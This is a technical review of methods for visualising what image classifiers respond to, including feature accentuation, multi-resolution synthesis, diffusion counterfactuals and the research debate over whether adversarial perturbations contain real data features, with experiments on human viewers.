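The method is of limited use for accentuations, which should show what the classifier responds to in one picture. A perturbation that works on hundreds of photographs shows what the classifier associates with a class in general. The realistic edited pictures in the same paper come from robust classifiers, so they are not evidence about standard ones.

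### The objective in feature accentuation

*Feature Accentuation* keeps the focus on one seed. It raises a chosen score $S$ while penalizing the change in an early layer's activity $h$:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[S\big(\tau(x_z)\big) - \lambda\,\big\lVert h\big(\tau(x_z)\big) - h\big(\tau(x_0)\big)\big\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the seed, $z$ is a list of wave strengths and positions, $x_z$ is the picture those waves add up to, $\tau$ is a random augmentation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

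The optimization starts from the values of $z$ that reproduce the seed and runs for 100 steps. At each step, the program draws 16 random crops, with sides between 5% and 99% of the picture's, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about five grey levels. It applies the same crops and noise to the seed, so the penalty compares matching views. It then averages the objective over the 16 views and updates $z$. Most of the experiments used InceptionV1, a convolutional ImageNet classifier with standard training.

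The researchers varied the main ingredients and compared the results by eye:

| Ingredient | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Pixels | Adversarial noise |
| Representation | Frequencies (Fourier) | Visible, meaningful changes |
| Representation | Frequencies with the seed's wave strengths held constant | Visible changes, but noisier and with less contrast |
| Crops | Small crops only | Sharp detail, with tiny hallucinations |
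| Crops | Full range of sizes | Sharp detail with fewer hallucinations |
| Distance penalty | On pixels | Faint patterns across the whole picture |
| Distance penalty | On an early layer | Changes concentrated on relevant parts |
| Distance penalty | On a late layer | Distortions and hallucinations |

For each setting of the representation and penalty layer, the researchers generated pictures at six values of $\lambda$ and chose the most natural-looking one. This is a reasonable way to show each setting at its best, but it makes their judgement part of the image prior.

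### What the frequency representation and the crops change

The frequency representation can express every picture that pixels can. It makes a difference because it changes how fast each pattern grows. Let $w_k$ be the weight that the method gives to frequency $k$, so that the picture contains this frequency with strength $w_k z_k$. If the score's slope along that frequency is $g_k$, its slope with respect to $z_k$ is $w_k g_k$. A plain gradient step then changes the picture by

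$$w_k \cdot \eta\, w_k g_k = \eta\, w_k^2\, g_k.$$

If the weight is inversely proportional to the frequency and the slopes are equal, a pattern with 100 waves across the picture grows 10,000 times more slowly than one with a single wave. *Feature Accentuation* uses Adam, an optimizer that makes the steps in different values of $z$ more nearly equal, so the difference would be closer to a factor of 100. Fine noise is still possible, but it has little time to build up in 100 steps, so the number of steps is also part of the prior.

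Suppressing fine detail isn't enough to make an edit look natural. MACO, the version with constant wave strengths, only lets the optimization shift the waves, so the edit has exactly as much fine detail as the seed. Its results were noisier than those of the looser Fourier version, and the researchers suspect MACO is too constrained.

The crops work against noise that depends on exact pixel positions. A crop 5% as wide as a 224-pixel picture is about 11 pixels wide, and the program enlarges it about 20 times to fill the network's input. Single-pixel grain turns into coarse blocks at that scale, so a pattern tuned to the full picture is unlikely to help. Very small crops also show only textures and fragments, so they probably favour features that the classifier can recognise locally over those that depend on an animal's whole outline.

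The added noise matters less than the crops. Accentuations worked well without noise. Moderate noise tended to confine the changes to smaller areas, and with a lot of noise, the penalty dominated and the picture hardly changed.

### Why the penalty uses an early layer

*Feature Accentuation* explains the problem with pixel distance using three grey pictures. One is uniformly dark, one is uniformly slightly lighter, and one has stripes of both shades. If the shades are 100 and 102 grey levels and each picture has 224 by 224 pixels, the two uniform pictures are 1.8 apart in $\ell_2$ norm, but the striped picture is only 1.2 from either of them. To a viewer, the striped picture looks the most different of the three.

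An early layer of a network gives an ordering closer to the viewer's, because many of its units detect edges. A simple edge detector subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, so its output is zero everywhere on both uniform pictures and two grey levels at every stripe boundary. A penalty on early-layer activity therefore discourages faint patterns more strongly than a penalty on pixels does.

This can reverse the order of the slopes that make standard gradients noisy. In the earlier example, the score rose by 4 points per unit of pixel change for a noise pattern and by 0.2 for a visible one. If each unit of noise changes the early layer's activity by 40 units, but each unit of the visible pattern changes it by only 1, then the visible pattern raises the score more per unit of activity, by 0.2 points compared with 0.1 for the noise.

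A late layer fails because its activity depends less on exact positions and colours, so the optimization can change the picture a great deal with little effect on that activity. Similar distortions appear when researchers reconstruct a picture from late-layer activity alone.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The penalty has no visible effect when $\lambda$ is very small, and the edited image looks the same as the seed when $\lambda$ is very large. *Feature Accentuation* calls the interval between these extremes the sensitive region. The upper limit exists because, for small edits, the gain in score and the penalty both grow in proportion to the size of the edit. If no direction gains more than $\lambda$ points per unit of activity distance, no small edit raises the score by more than the penalty.

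To locate this region, the researchers optimized 50 images towards their second-highest logit on InceptionV1 and on VGG11, with values of $\lambda$ from one millionth to one million. The region differed considerably between the two networks but much less between images. A user can therefore find a suitable $\lambda$ for a layer once and reuse it for other images.

Variation between networks is unsurprising, because $\lambda$ depends on arbitrary units. Multiplying an early layer's activity by ten and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by ten would leave the classifier's outputs unchanged for every picture. But the penalty would be ten times as large, so $\lambda$ would have to be ten times smaller to give the same edit. Equal values of $\lambda$ therefore don't make accentuations from two models comparable. The sensitive region also doesn't determine which edit inside it is the right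 explanation, since a user can choose a faint or a strong version of the same feature.

The step size also matters, because steps that work when the optimization starts from noise can move a photograph far from the seed early on, and it may never return. Different runs with the same objective can therefore produce different accentuations. The method also worked on the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, with $\lambda$ set for each model and the other settings kept the same.

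A final step addresses the misleading "school bus" edit of the iguana. It uses an attribution map, a heatmap of the regions that influence the score, to decide how much of the edit to show in each place. Most attribution methods rescale each image's map separately, which makes weak evidence look strong. *Feature Accentuation* compares each map with those of many natural images, so a picture with little evidence for the feature can remain entirely unedited. But the masked picture is no longer the one the optimization produced, and its appearance depends on the chosen thresholds.

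The paper concludes that its explanations are attributable only to the model under study, because the method uses no robust or generative network. This is largely right for class-specific content, since neither the frequency weights nor the crops contain any information about turtles or school buses. But optimizing pixels directly on the same model gives adversarial noise, which also raises the score. Many changes to the image can raise the score, and the priors select a readable one. Whether the model relies on the same features in natural photographs is a separate question, which the paper addresses with tests of internal activity, randomized weights and human predictions.

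### Building an image from many resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained natural-looking pictures from CLIP models with a different representation. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into lists of 512 numbers, and the optimization makes the two lists point in the same direction. The picture is a sum of components $P_r$ with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, each enlarged to full size:

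$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{224} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The tanh function keeps every value between 0 and 1. The optimization adjusts all components together for 100 steps. Each step averages over 32 views with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and noise of about 51 grey levels, ten times as strong as the noise in *Feature Accentuation*.

Optimizing the pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding augmentation and using three CLIP models instead of one produced some structure, but not a coherent picture. Also optimizing at multiple resolutions made the picture look natural. Fort and Whitaker report that neither multiple resolutions nor augmentation is enough alone, but that a single CLIP model is enough when both are used.

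They acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why this works, but a rough calculation explains part of it. A pattern with $k$ waves across the picture fits into every component with at least $2k$ pixels per side. One pixel of an $r$-by-$r$ component covers $(224/r)^2$ pixels of the picture, so it collects the gradient from all of them and changes all of them. A plain gradient step therefore multiplies the gradient at $k$ waves by about

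$$\sum_{r=2k}^{224}\left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2 \approx 224^2\left(\frac{1}{2k} - \frac{1}{224}\right).$$

The factor is about 2,300 for 10 waves and 27 for 100 waves, so the coarser pattern grows about 85 times as fast for the same slope.

For coarse patterns, the factor is roughly proportional to $1/k$. If the gradient were equally strong at all frequencies, the power of the resulting change (its strength squared) would fall as $1/k^2$. Natural photographs have this spectrum, and so did Fort and Whitaker's pictures. The calculation suggests that the representation alone could produce it, so the spectrum is poor evidence that CLIP has learned what natural images look like. The recognisable content is better evidence, because a sum of resolutions contains no information about volcanoes or snow.

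Fort and Whitaker also used the method to edit real photographs. Starting from one scene, they changed the road surface, added a volcano in the background and changed the season to winter, while the layout stayed recognisable.

Some of Fort and Whitaker's adjustments improve the pictures but make them worse as explanations of the model. CLIP responds to written words, so the optimization tends to spell out the caption inside the image. To prevent this, they gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the objective. They also discouraged "multiple exposure" and encouraged phrases such as "volumetric lighting". The lettering was unattractive, but suppressing it hid a real feature that the model responds to.

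They also found that some CLIP models produced much worse pictures than others, for no obvious reason. These models may have learned fewer visible features, or their gradients may contain noise that this prior doesn't suppress, and a failed edit doesn't show which.

### Gradients from a second model

A second trained network, such as a diffusion model, is a much more specific prior than a preference for coarse patterns. Many visual counterfactual methods use a classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reported that steering with a standard classifier produced only very small changes, similar to adversarial examples.

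Its solution is to take the gradient from a robust classifier and bend it towards the standard classifier's gradient. Let $v$ and $w$ be the standard and robust gradients, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$, the method uses $w$ unchanged. Otherwise it uses the vector closest to $w$ that lies within the angle $\alpha$ of $v$. The direction of this vector is

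$$u = \cos\alpha\; v + \sin\alpha\; n,$$

where $n$ is the direction of the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. Researchers call this *cone projection*. If $\alpha$ is below 90°, a small enough step along $u$ raises the standard classifier's score.

Even with that guarantee, the robust classifier can produce most of the visible change. Suppose $\alpha$ is 60°, the robust gradient is entirely visible, and the standard gradient has a visible part of length 1 for every 10 units of noise. The standard classifier then contributes $0.5v$, whose visible part has a length of about 0.05. The robust classifier contributes $0.87n$, which is almost entirely visible. The robust classifier therefore produces about 17 times as much visible change as the standard classifier, even though every step raises the standard classifier's score.

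Measurements suggest that this situation is normal. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) compared the gradients of the standard and robust classifiers for 100 images over 100 steps and found that the angle between them exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. It concluded that the changes can't be attributed to the standard classifier alone. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) applied the method to a random classifier, whose gradients contain no information about the target class. The robust classifier still supplied meaningful directions through the cone projection.

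*Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) used a plain classifier for diabetic eye disease to steer a diffusion model's edits to images of healthy retinas, and the resulting lesions were hardly noticeable. With a robust classifier or cone projection, the lesions looked realistic. A doctor could easily take them for signs of disease that the plain classifier had learned, although the robust classifier may have supplied most of their appearance. The diffusion model could also contribute features, since it removed lesions from images of diseased retinas even when the plain classifier steered it.

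Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, replaced the standard classifier that steers a diffusion model with a robust one, to generate better pictures rather than to explain a model. Their diffusion model already received the class label as an input, and without any classifier its ImageNet pictures had an FID of 5.91. Steering with a standard classifier improved this to 2.97, and with a robust one to 2.85. The difference between the two classifiers was small because the diffusion model already produced recognisable pictures of the class on its own.

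*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* aims to explain standard VGG-19 classifiers. The method starts with the input photograph and an arbitrary real image of the target class, such as a dog if the input is a cat. StyleGAN, a generative network, produces a path of pictures between them. The method then adjusts the path so that the activity of a robust ResNet-50 changes as little as possible from one picture to the next. It uses the standard classifier's loss only after this adjustment. It then repeatedly shortens the path by moving the endpoint as close to the input as possible while the classifier still assigns the endpoint picture to the target class.

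The dog's features can thus come from the chosen dog photograph, StyleGAN or the robust network's measure of distance. The standard classifier's loss helps determine where the path ends, but the path already leads to a dog before that loss has any influence.

On animal faces, the final pictures changed the classifier's prediction in 95% of cases. Four comparison methods without the robust measure changed it in 92% to 98% of cases, although many of their edits were adversarial or distorted. One of the four measured distance with the standard classifier's own last feature layer. Readable and unreadable edits changed the classifier's prediction about equally often, so its predictions alone can't explain why the edits looked different.

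## Experiments on whether the noise contains real features of the data

Image priors and second models make a standard classifier's edits readable by removing most of the noise. If the noise contains patterns that help predict labels in ordinary photographs, these methods may also remove part of what the classifier uses.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Standard classifiers learn such patterns because ordinary datasets contain them, according to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* at level $\rho > 0$ if it tends to agree with the label:

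$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is *robustly useful* at level $\gamma$ if it still agrees after an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

The artificial task by Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and non-robust features. Its one strong input has a usefulness of 0.90, and the attacker's shift of 0.08 lowers this only to 0.82. The average of the 10,000 weak inputs, scaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of about 0.97, but the same shift changes this to −0.97. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it favours the non-robust feature.

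### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to teach a new network from adversarial perturbations alone. They first trained a standard classifier. For each training picture, they chose a target class and used PGD to find a small perturbation that made the classifier choose that class. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.5, about 2.3 grey levels per value. They replaced the correct label with the target, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "frog". Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

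In the random version, each picture's target was a random class, so the visible content carried almost no information about the new label. In the deterministic version, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs were labeled "frog" and all frogs were labeled "horse". The visible content then predicted the new label perfectly in training but was misleading in the test, where a network that had learned from it would call every ordinary dog a frog.

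| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained something that also occurs in unaltered photographs of the target class. If they had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new network would have learned to associate those quirks with "frog" and would not have recognized ordinary frogs, which lack them.

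The same features could explain why attacks transfer between networks. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target data from a ResNet-50, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that reached higher test accuracy.

### Filtering the data through a robust network

In a complementary experiment, the researchers tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training picture $x$, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until it produced nearly the same activity as $x$ in a robust network's last layer before the scores. (Engstrom and colleagues used the same kind of search to compare standard and robust networks.) They gave the new picture the label of $x$. Since they had chosen the starting picture independently of that label, its features should not help predict the label. The useful features in the new dataset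 should then be mainly those that the robust network uses. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way with a standard network, and its pictures mostly still looked like the starting pictures.

Standard training on the filtered pictures produced a partly robust classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with attacks that could change every value by up to 3 or 8 grey levels:

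| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Under attack, 3 levels | Under attack, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, pictures from a standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Standard, pictures from a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The training pictures therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same, but training on the filtered pictures achieves only part of what adversarial training does.

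### What follows for explanations with image priors

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that imposing priors on an explanation hides predictive features that standard models use. They argue that if a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both readable and faithful. The remedy would be to build human priors into training, so that the model relies on features people recognise.

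They also analyse a mathematical model in which this conclusion is easy to see. The pictures of class $y$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the best classifier takes the sign of the score $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, whose gradient is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose the pictures vary along two uncorrelated directions, a visible one with mean 1 and variance 1, and a faint one with mean 0.05 and variance 0.0001. The gradient then has a visible component of 1 and a faint component of 0.05/0.0001, or 500. Multiplying each component by the mean in its direction gives its typical contribution to the score, which is 1 for the visible direction and 25 for the faint one, so the noise dominates the decision as well as the gradient.

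For small enough attack budgets, they showed that robust training replaces each variance $v$ by

$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.103. The gradient's components are then 0.84 and 0.48, and the typical contributions are 0.84 and 0.02. The gradient has become more readable because the classifier now decides by a different direction.

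This example assumes that the faint direction is an excellent predictor. In the earlier example of stripes and noise, natural photographs hardly differed along the noise pattern, so the pattern contributed little despite its steep slope. The relabelling experiments show that real noise includes some predictive patterns, but they don't measure how much the first classifier relies on them in ordinary photographs, where it can also use visible features.

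### Could visible features have leaked into the perturbations?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work, with replies. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the relabelling result with their own code.

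In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the new network might have learned from faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then pushes it towards each new label and creates a correlation of 0.1. A network can learn from that correlation even though no viewer would notice the shift. With fixed targets, a cat relabelled "dog" would have a value of 0.9, which still points towards "cat", so the trace can't help the network classify real images correctly.

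Goh measured the leakage with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures after training on the random-target data, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target data. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, which is apparently the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share of the accuracy than in Goh's comparison, and nonlinear robust features might reveal more leakage. The fixed-target result is better evidence for non-robust features because leakage lowers accuracy in that experiment.

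Another concern is that a non-robust feature might be "contaminated", meaning that it mixes a useful robust feature with a fragile pattern that predicts nothing (Goh, 2019, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*). Such a mixture meets the definition of a non-robust feature, although an attack on it would reverse only the fragile pattern. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers answered that a network trained on fixed-target data would then associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary pictures. Their networks did not fail, so contamination can't be the full explanation.

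Eric Wallace, another commenter, showed that networks can learn from wrong labels even without adversarial noise, for example when the labels are a model's own mistakes on its training pictures. The original researchers suggested that a model might call many green pictures "frog". A new network could learn from those mistakes that green goes with frogs, which is partly true. In the fixed-target data, though, only the perturbation connects a dog with frogs, so the useful information must be in the perturbation.

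### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one classifier without containing useful features. The attack involves the classifier $f$ and ten other networks $f_i$, which have the same design but different random starting weights. At each step, it moves the picture towards the target class $t$ for $f$ and towards the correct class $y$ for the others:

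$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_k - \alpha\big[\nabla L(f, x_k, t) + \mathbb{E}_i \nabla L(f_i, x_k, y)\big]\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The second term counteracts any pattern that would make all the networks classify a dog as a plane, so the patterns that remain affect mainly $f$.

Nakkiran tested both attacks on new networks and then repeated the fixed-target experiment. Each attack had an $\ell_2$ version with a budget of 2.5, or about 11.5 grey levels per value on average, and an $\ell_\infty$ version that could change each value by up to 8 levels.

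| Attack | Fools $f$ | Also fools a new network | Test accuracy after training, correct labels | Test accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

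The last column counts "frog" as the correct answer for a dog, because the training pictures that visibly show dogs are labeled "frog". Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned almost entirely from this visible content. Two perturbations can therefore fool the same classifier equally well even though only one contains features of the target class.

The PGD results also limit the original claim that networks trained on fixed-target data learned the non-robust features better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ result is consistent with it, at 33.2% against 27.3%, but with the $\ell_\infty$ attack the visible content had more influence.

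Nakkiran showed with another dataset that a classifier can be vulnerable without any vulnerable pattern in the data. Each picture was all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes even under very large perturbations. But a ResNet-18 learned 10,000 training pictures almost perfectly, including the wrong labels. Changing each pixel value by 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, then flipped its prediction for nearly every test picture. Stopping the training after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

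The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't exclude such weaknesses, so Nakkiran considers it vacuous. For any robust feature $f$, one can define a function $f'$ that equals $f$ on every natural picture but reverses its value on slightly altered pictures that never occur. Then $f'$ is useful and non-robust, though nothing in the data makes it fragile. The training experiments are a stricter test than the definition, because a new network has to learn the pattern and apply it to photographs.

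In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples come from flaws in a model. They argued that useful non-robust features also exist, so repairing the flaws would not remove all vulnerability. They saw the new perturbations' failure to transfer as support for the link between transfer and shared features. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of transfer against learning, it fit the existing trend.

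### How often ordinary attacks use features

Nakkiran designed perturbations to avoid useful features, which leaves open how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford and colleagues proposed a measure for individual pictures. They call a perturbation that doesn't add or remove features of the data an *adversarial bug*. To detect one, they train four more networks like the attacked one but from different random starts, and average their output probabilities into $\tilde f$. The measure is

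$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho},$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. The denominator $\rho$ is the average distance between real pictures of the original class and real pictures of the target class. A value of 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' output as much as replacing a real dog with a real frog would. A value near 0 means that it affected only the attacked network.

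The table gives the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Largest change per value, in grey levels | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
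| 32 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

On standard networks, the smallest attacks were mostly bugs, while larger ones mostly affected the other networks too. The high shares for the robust CIFAR-10 network are based on far fewer successful attacks. At 5 grey levels, it still classified 78.8% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for the standard network.

A second test supports the distinction. The networks were trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, so features learned from the data should survive such changes. When Crawford and colleagues altered PGD examples in these ways, 95.1% kept their target label. Only 3.9% of the examples they built with Nakkiran's method did, while 85.7% returned to the correct label.

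*Sharpness-aware minimization* trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10, it removed many bugs without making the learned features more robust. The share below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% for one-level attacks, but the average $\ell_2$ norm needed to alter data features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

The percentages depend on the cutoff between bugs and feature-based perturbations, which Crawford and colleagues regard as the ends of a continuum. The comparison networks also shared the attacked network's design and training procedure, so an effect on all of them could come from a weakness of that design rather than from the data. The training results reduce this concern. New networks reached 33.4% after training on ordinary fixed-target data, but 7.8% when the perturbations came from Nakkiran's method.

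The noisy ImageNet edits by Kaur and colleagues averaged 26 grey levels, larger than the size at which bugs became rare on standard CIFAR-10 networks. If the same holds for larger photographs, much of that noise would also affect other networks, even though people can't interpret it.

### Whether the features help other ways of learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a pattern that helps a classifier should count as a real feature only if it remains useful when a network learns in a different way. They built datasets from robust and standard classifiers, as in the filtering experiment, and trained networks on them with and without labels.

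The three methods without labels were diffusion modelling, contrastive learning (which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture) and masked image modelling (which teaches it to fill in hidden patches). A linear classifier then learned the labels from each network's internal activity. Li and colleagues divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural pictures.

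On Tiny ImageNet, the pictures with non-robust features gave 64.5% of the normal accuracy when the network learned from labels, but 14.1% with the diffusion model and 7.4% with contrastive learning. The pictures with robust features gave 88.0%, 86.1% and 77.5%. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design that had learned in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

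This drop is partly unsurprising, because the non-robust pictures visibly show something unrelated to their labels, and nothing in the training of a network that never sees the labels favors a faint class pattern over the visible content. But contrastive learning can use faint patterns of the right kind. On CIFAR-10 pictures built from a contrastive network's noise, it reached 41.80%, while learning from labels reached 22.18%. Each method seems to find its own faint patterns, though the separation is not absolute, because simplifying the contrastive attack made it transfer better to classification.

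An accentuation should be judged by whether it shows what the classifier uses, not by whether other methods find the same features useful. If a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, a faithful explanation would have to show the watermark, even if a network that learned to fill in hidden patches ignored it. The results of Li and colleagues are evidence that the noise contains little information about horses in general, but not that a standard classifier ignores it.

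They also questioned the robust dataset. A network trained on it labelled only 12.37% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4 grey levels, and they suspected that robust features are not enough for a robust model. Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that a network trained on robust pictures still learns non-robust features. When they attacked such a network with changes of 8 levels, only 9.6% of the successful attacks were below their 0.10 threshold, so most were not bugs. They then used that network to build another dataset, and its pictures looked like the unrelated starting pictures, as they do for a standard network. A network could learn non-robust features from robust pictures if robust features are made up of fragile ones, a kind of entanglement that *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes. In that case, a picture that looks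 clean to people may still teach a network to use patterns they can't see.

### Shapes that appear when many networks' noise is averaged

If the adversarial noise mixes features shared across networks with patterns that depend on a single network's weights, averaging over networks should cancel those patterns and leave the shared features. Averaging within one model would not cancel them. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged over 270 ImageNet classifiers. For each photograph, they made ten copies with slight random noise added, computed a perturbation for every copy on every network, and averaged all 2,700.

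The attacks pushed 200 photographs from 20 classes away from their correct labels, with no target label. Perturbations from a single ResNet-50 looked like noise, but the averaged perturbations showed the object in the photograph, such as the outline of a shark, with light and dark reversed. Adding such a pattern to the photograph reduces the object's contrast.

People who saw only the averaged patterns, with their contrast raised, chose the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, against 5% by guessing. A VGG-16 that had not contributed to the average classified 56.0% of these patterns correctly, but only 5.5% of the perturbations from the single network. The averaged patterns also worked better as attacks. With every value shifted by about five grey levels, they reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while the single network's perturbations reduced it to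 63.3%.

This is evidence that noise from standard classifiers contains hidden readable features, and that no image prior is needed to supply them. It doesn't show that everything the networks share is readable. Menn and colleagues tested how much the readable part matters by keeping the perturbation only inside the object's outline. Accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, whereas perturbing only the background left it between 60.6% and 69.0%. But the area inside the outline also contains any unreadable texture that the networks respond to, so the test shows where the effective part of the perturbation is but doesn't show that the visible shape causes the errors.

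Averaging also makes the picture show what 270 networks have in common. A feature that only one of them had learned would almost disappear, along with that network's bugs.

### Which noise counts as a feature the model uses

Noise that fools only one network and teaches a new network nothing about the target class should not count as a feature of the data. The leftover starting weights in the two-layer theorem of Melamed and colleagues would produce such noise. It raises the target class's score, so it does show a direction the classifier is sensitive to, but it doesn't help the classifier recognise a horse in an ordinary photograph.

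The evidence that noise contains real features of the data is much stronger if a new network can learn from the noise and then label ordinary photographs correctly, as in the fixed-target experiment. An attack's transfer to other networks is weaker evidence because, in the superposition account, networks that store their features in the same overlapping arrangement can be vulnerable to the same attack even if its overall pattern predicts nothing in natural images.

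A model *uses* a predictive pattern only if the pattern also affects that model's scores on natural photographs, and none of these experiments measured this for the original classifier. They do show that a pattern people can't read can be a real feature, so a readable accentuation of a standard classifier may leave out something the classifier uses. PGD noise can also contain bugs, so the lack of an image prior doesn't by itself make the raw edit a faithful explanation.

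## Experiments with human viewers

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who made an edit also judged whether people could read it, but Menn and colleagues asked people to name their averaged perturbations. Other groups have also measured what viewers report, usually by showing each picture briefly and offering a fixed list of answers.

### Changing the category that people report

Gaziv and colleagues edited photographs from Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They made the edits with four ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at budgets of 1, 3 and 10. PGD pushed each photograph either away from its correct category, with no chosen target, or towards one of the other eight.

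The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen for another 200, and then chose one of nine labelled buttons with no time limit. A few trials showed a plain circle or triangle. The researchers used errors on these trials to estimate how often each participant answered at random, and corrected the other results accordingly.

Edits with a norm of 30 change each value by an average of 20 grey levels. At that size, edits from the robust network trained at a budget of 3 led people to report a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the edits were aimed at a chosen category, people reported that category about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Edits from the standard network hardly disrupted recognition at any norm up to 30, and they did not make people more likely to report the target. Random noise of the same size also leaves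 recognition intact, so the robust network's edits must have worked because of their pattern rather than their size.

For comparison, the researchers also blended each photograph with a real picture of the target category, up to the same norm of 30. This had no measurable effect on viewers, and the robust network's edits were far more effective at that norm. A change of 30 covers less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, so blending leaves only a faint trace of the second picture.

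These edits were ten times as large as the changes the network was trained to resist. Tsipras and colleagues had already judged by eye that edits far above the training limit were readable, and the viewers' reports confirm this.

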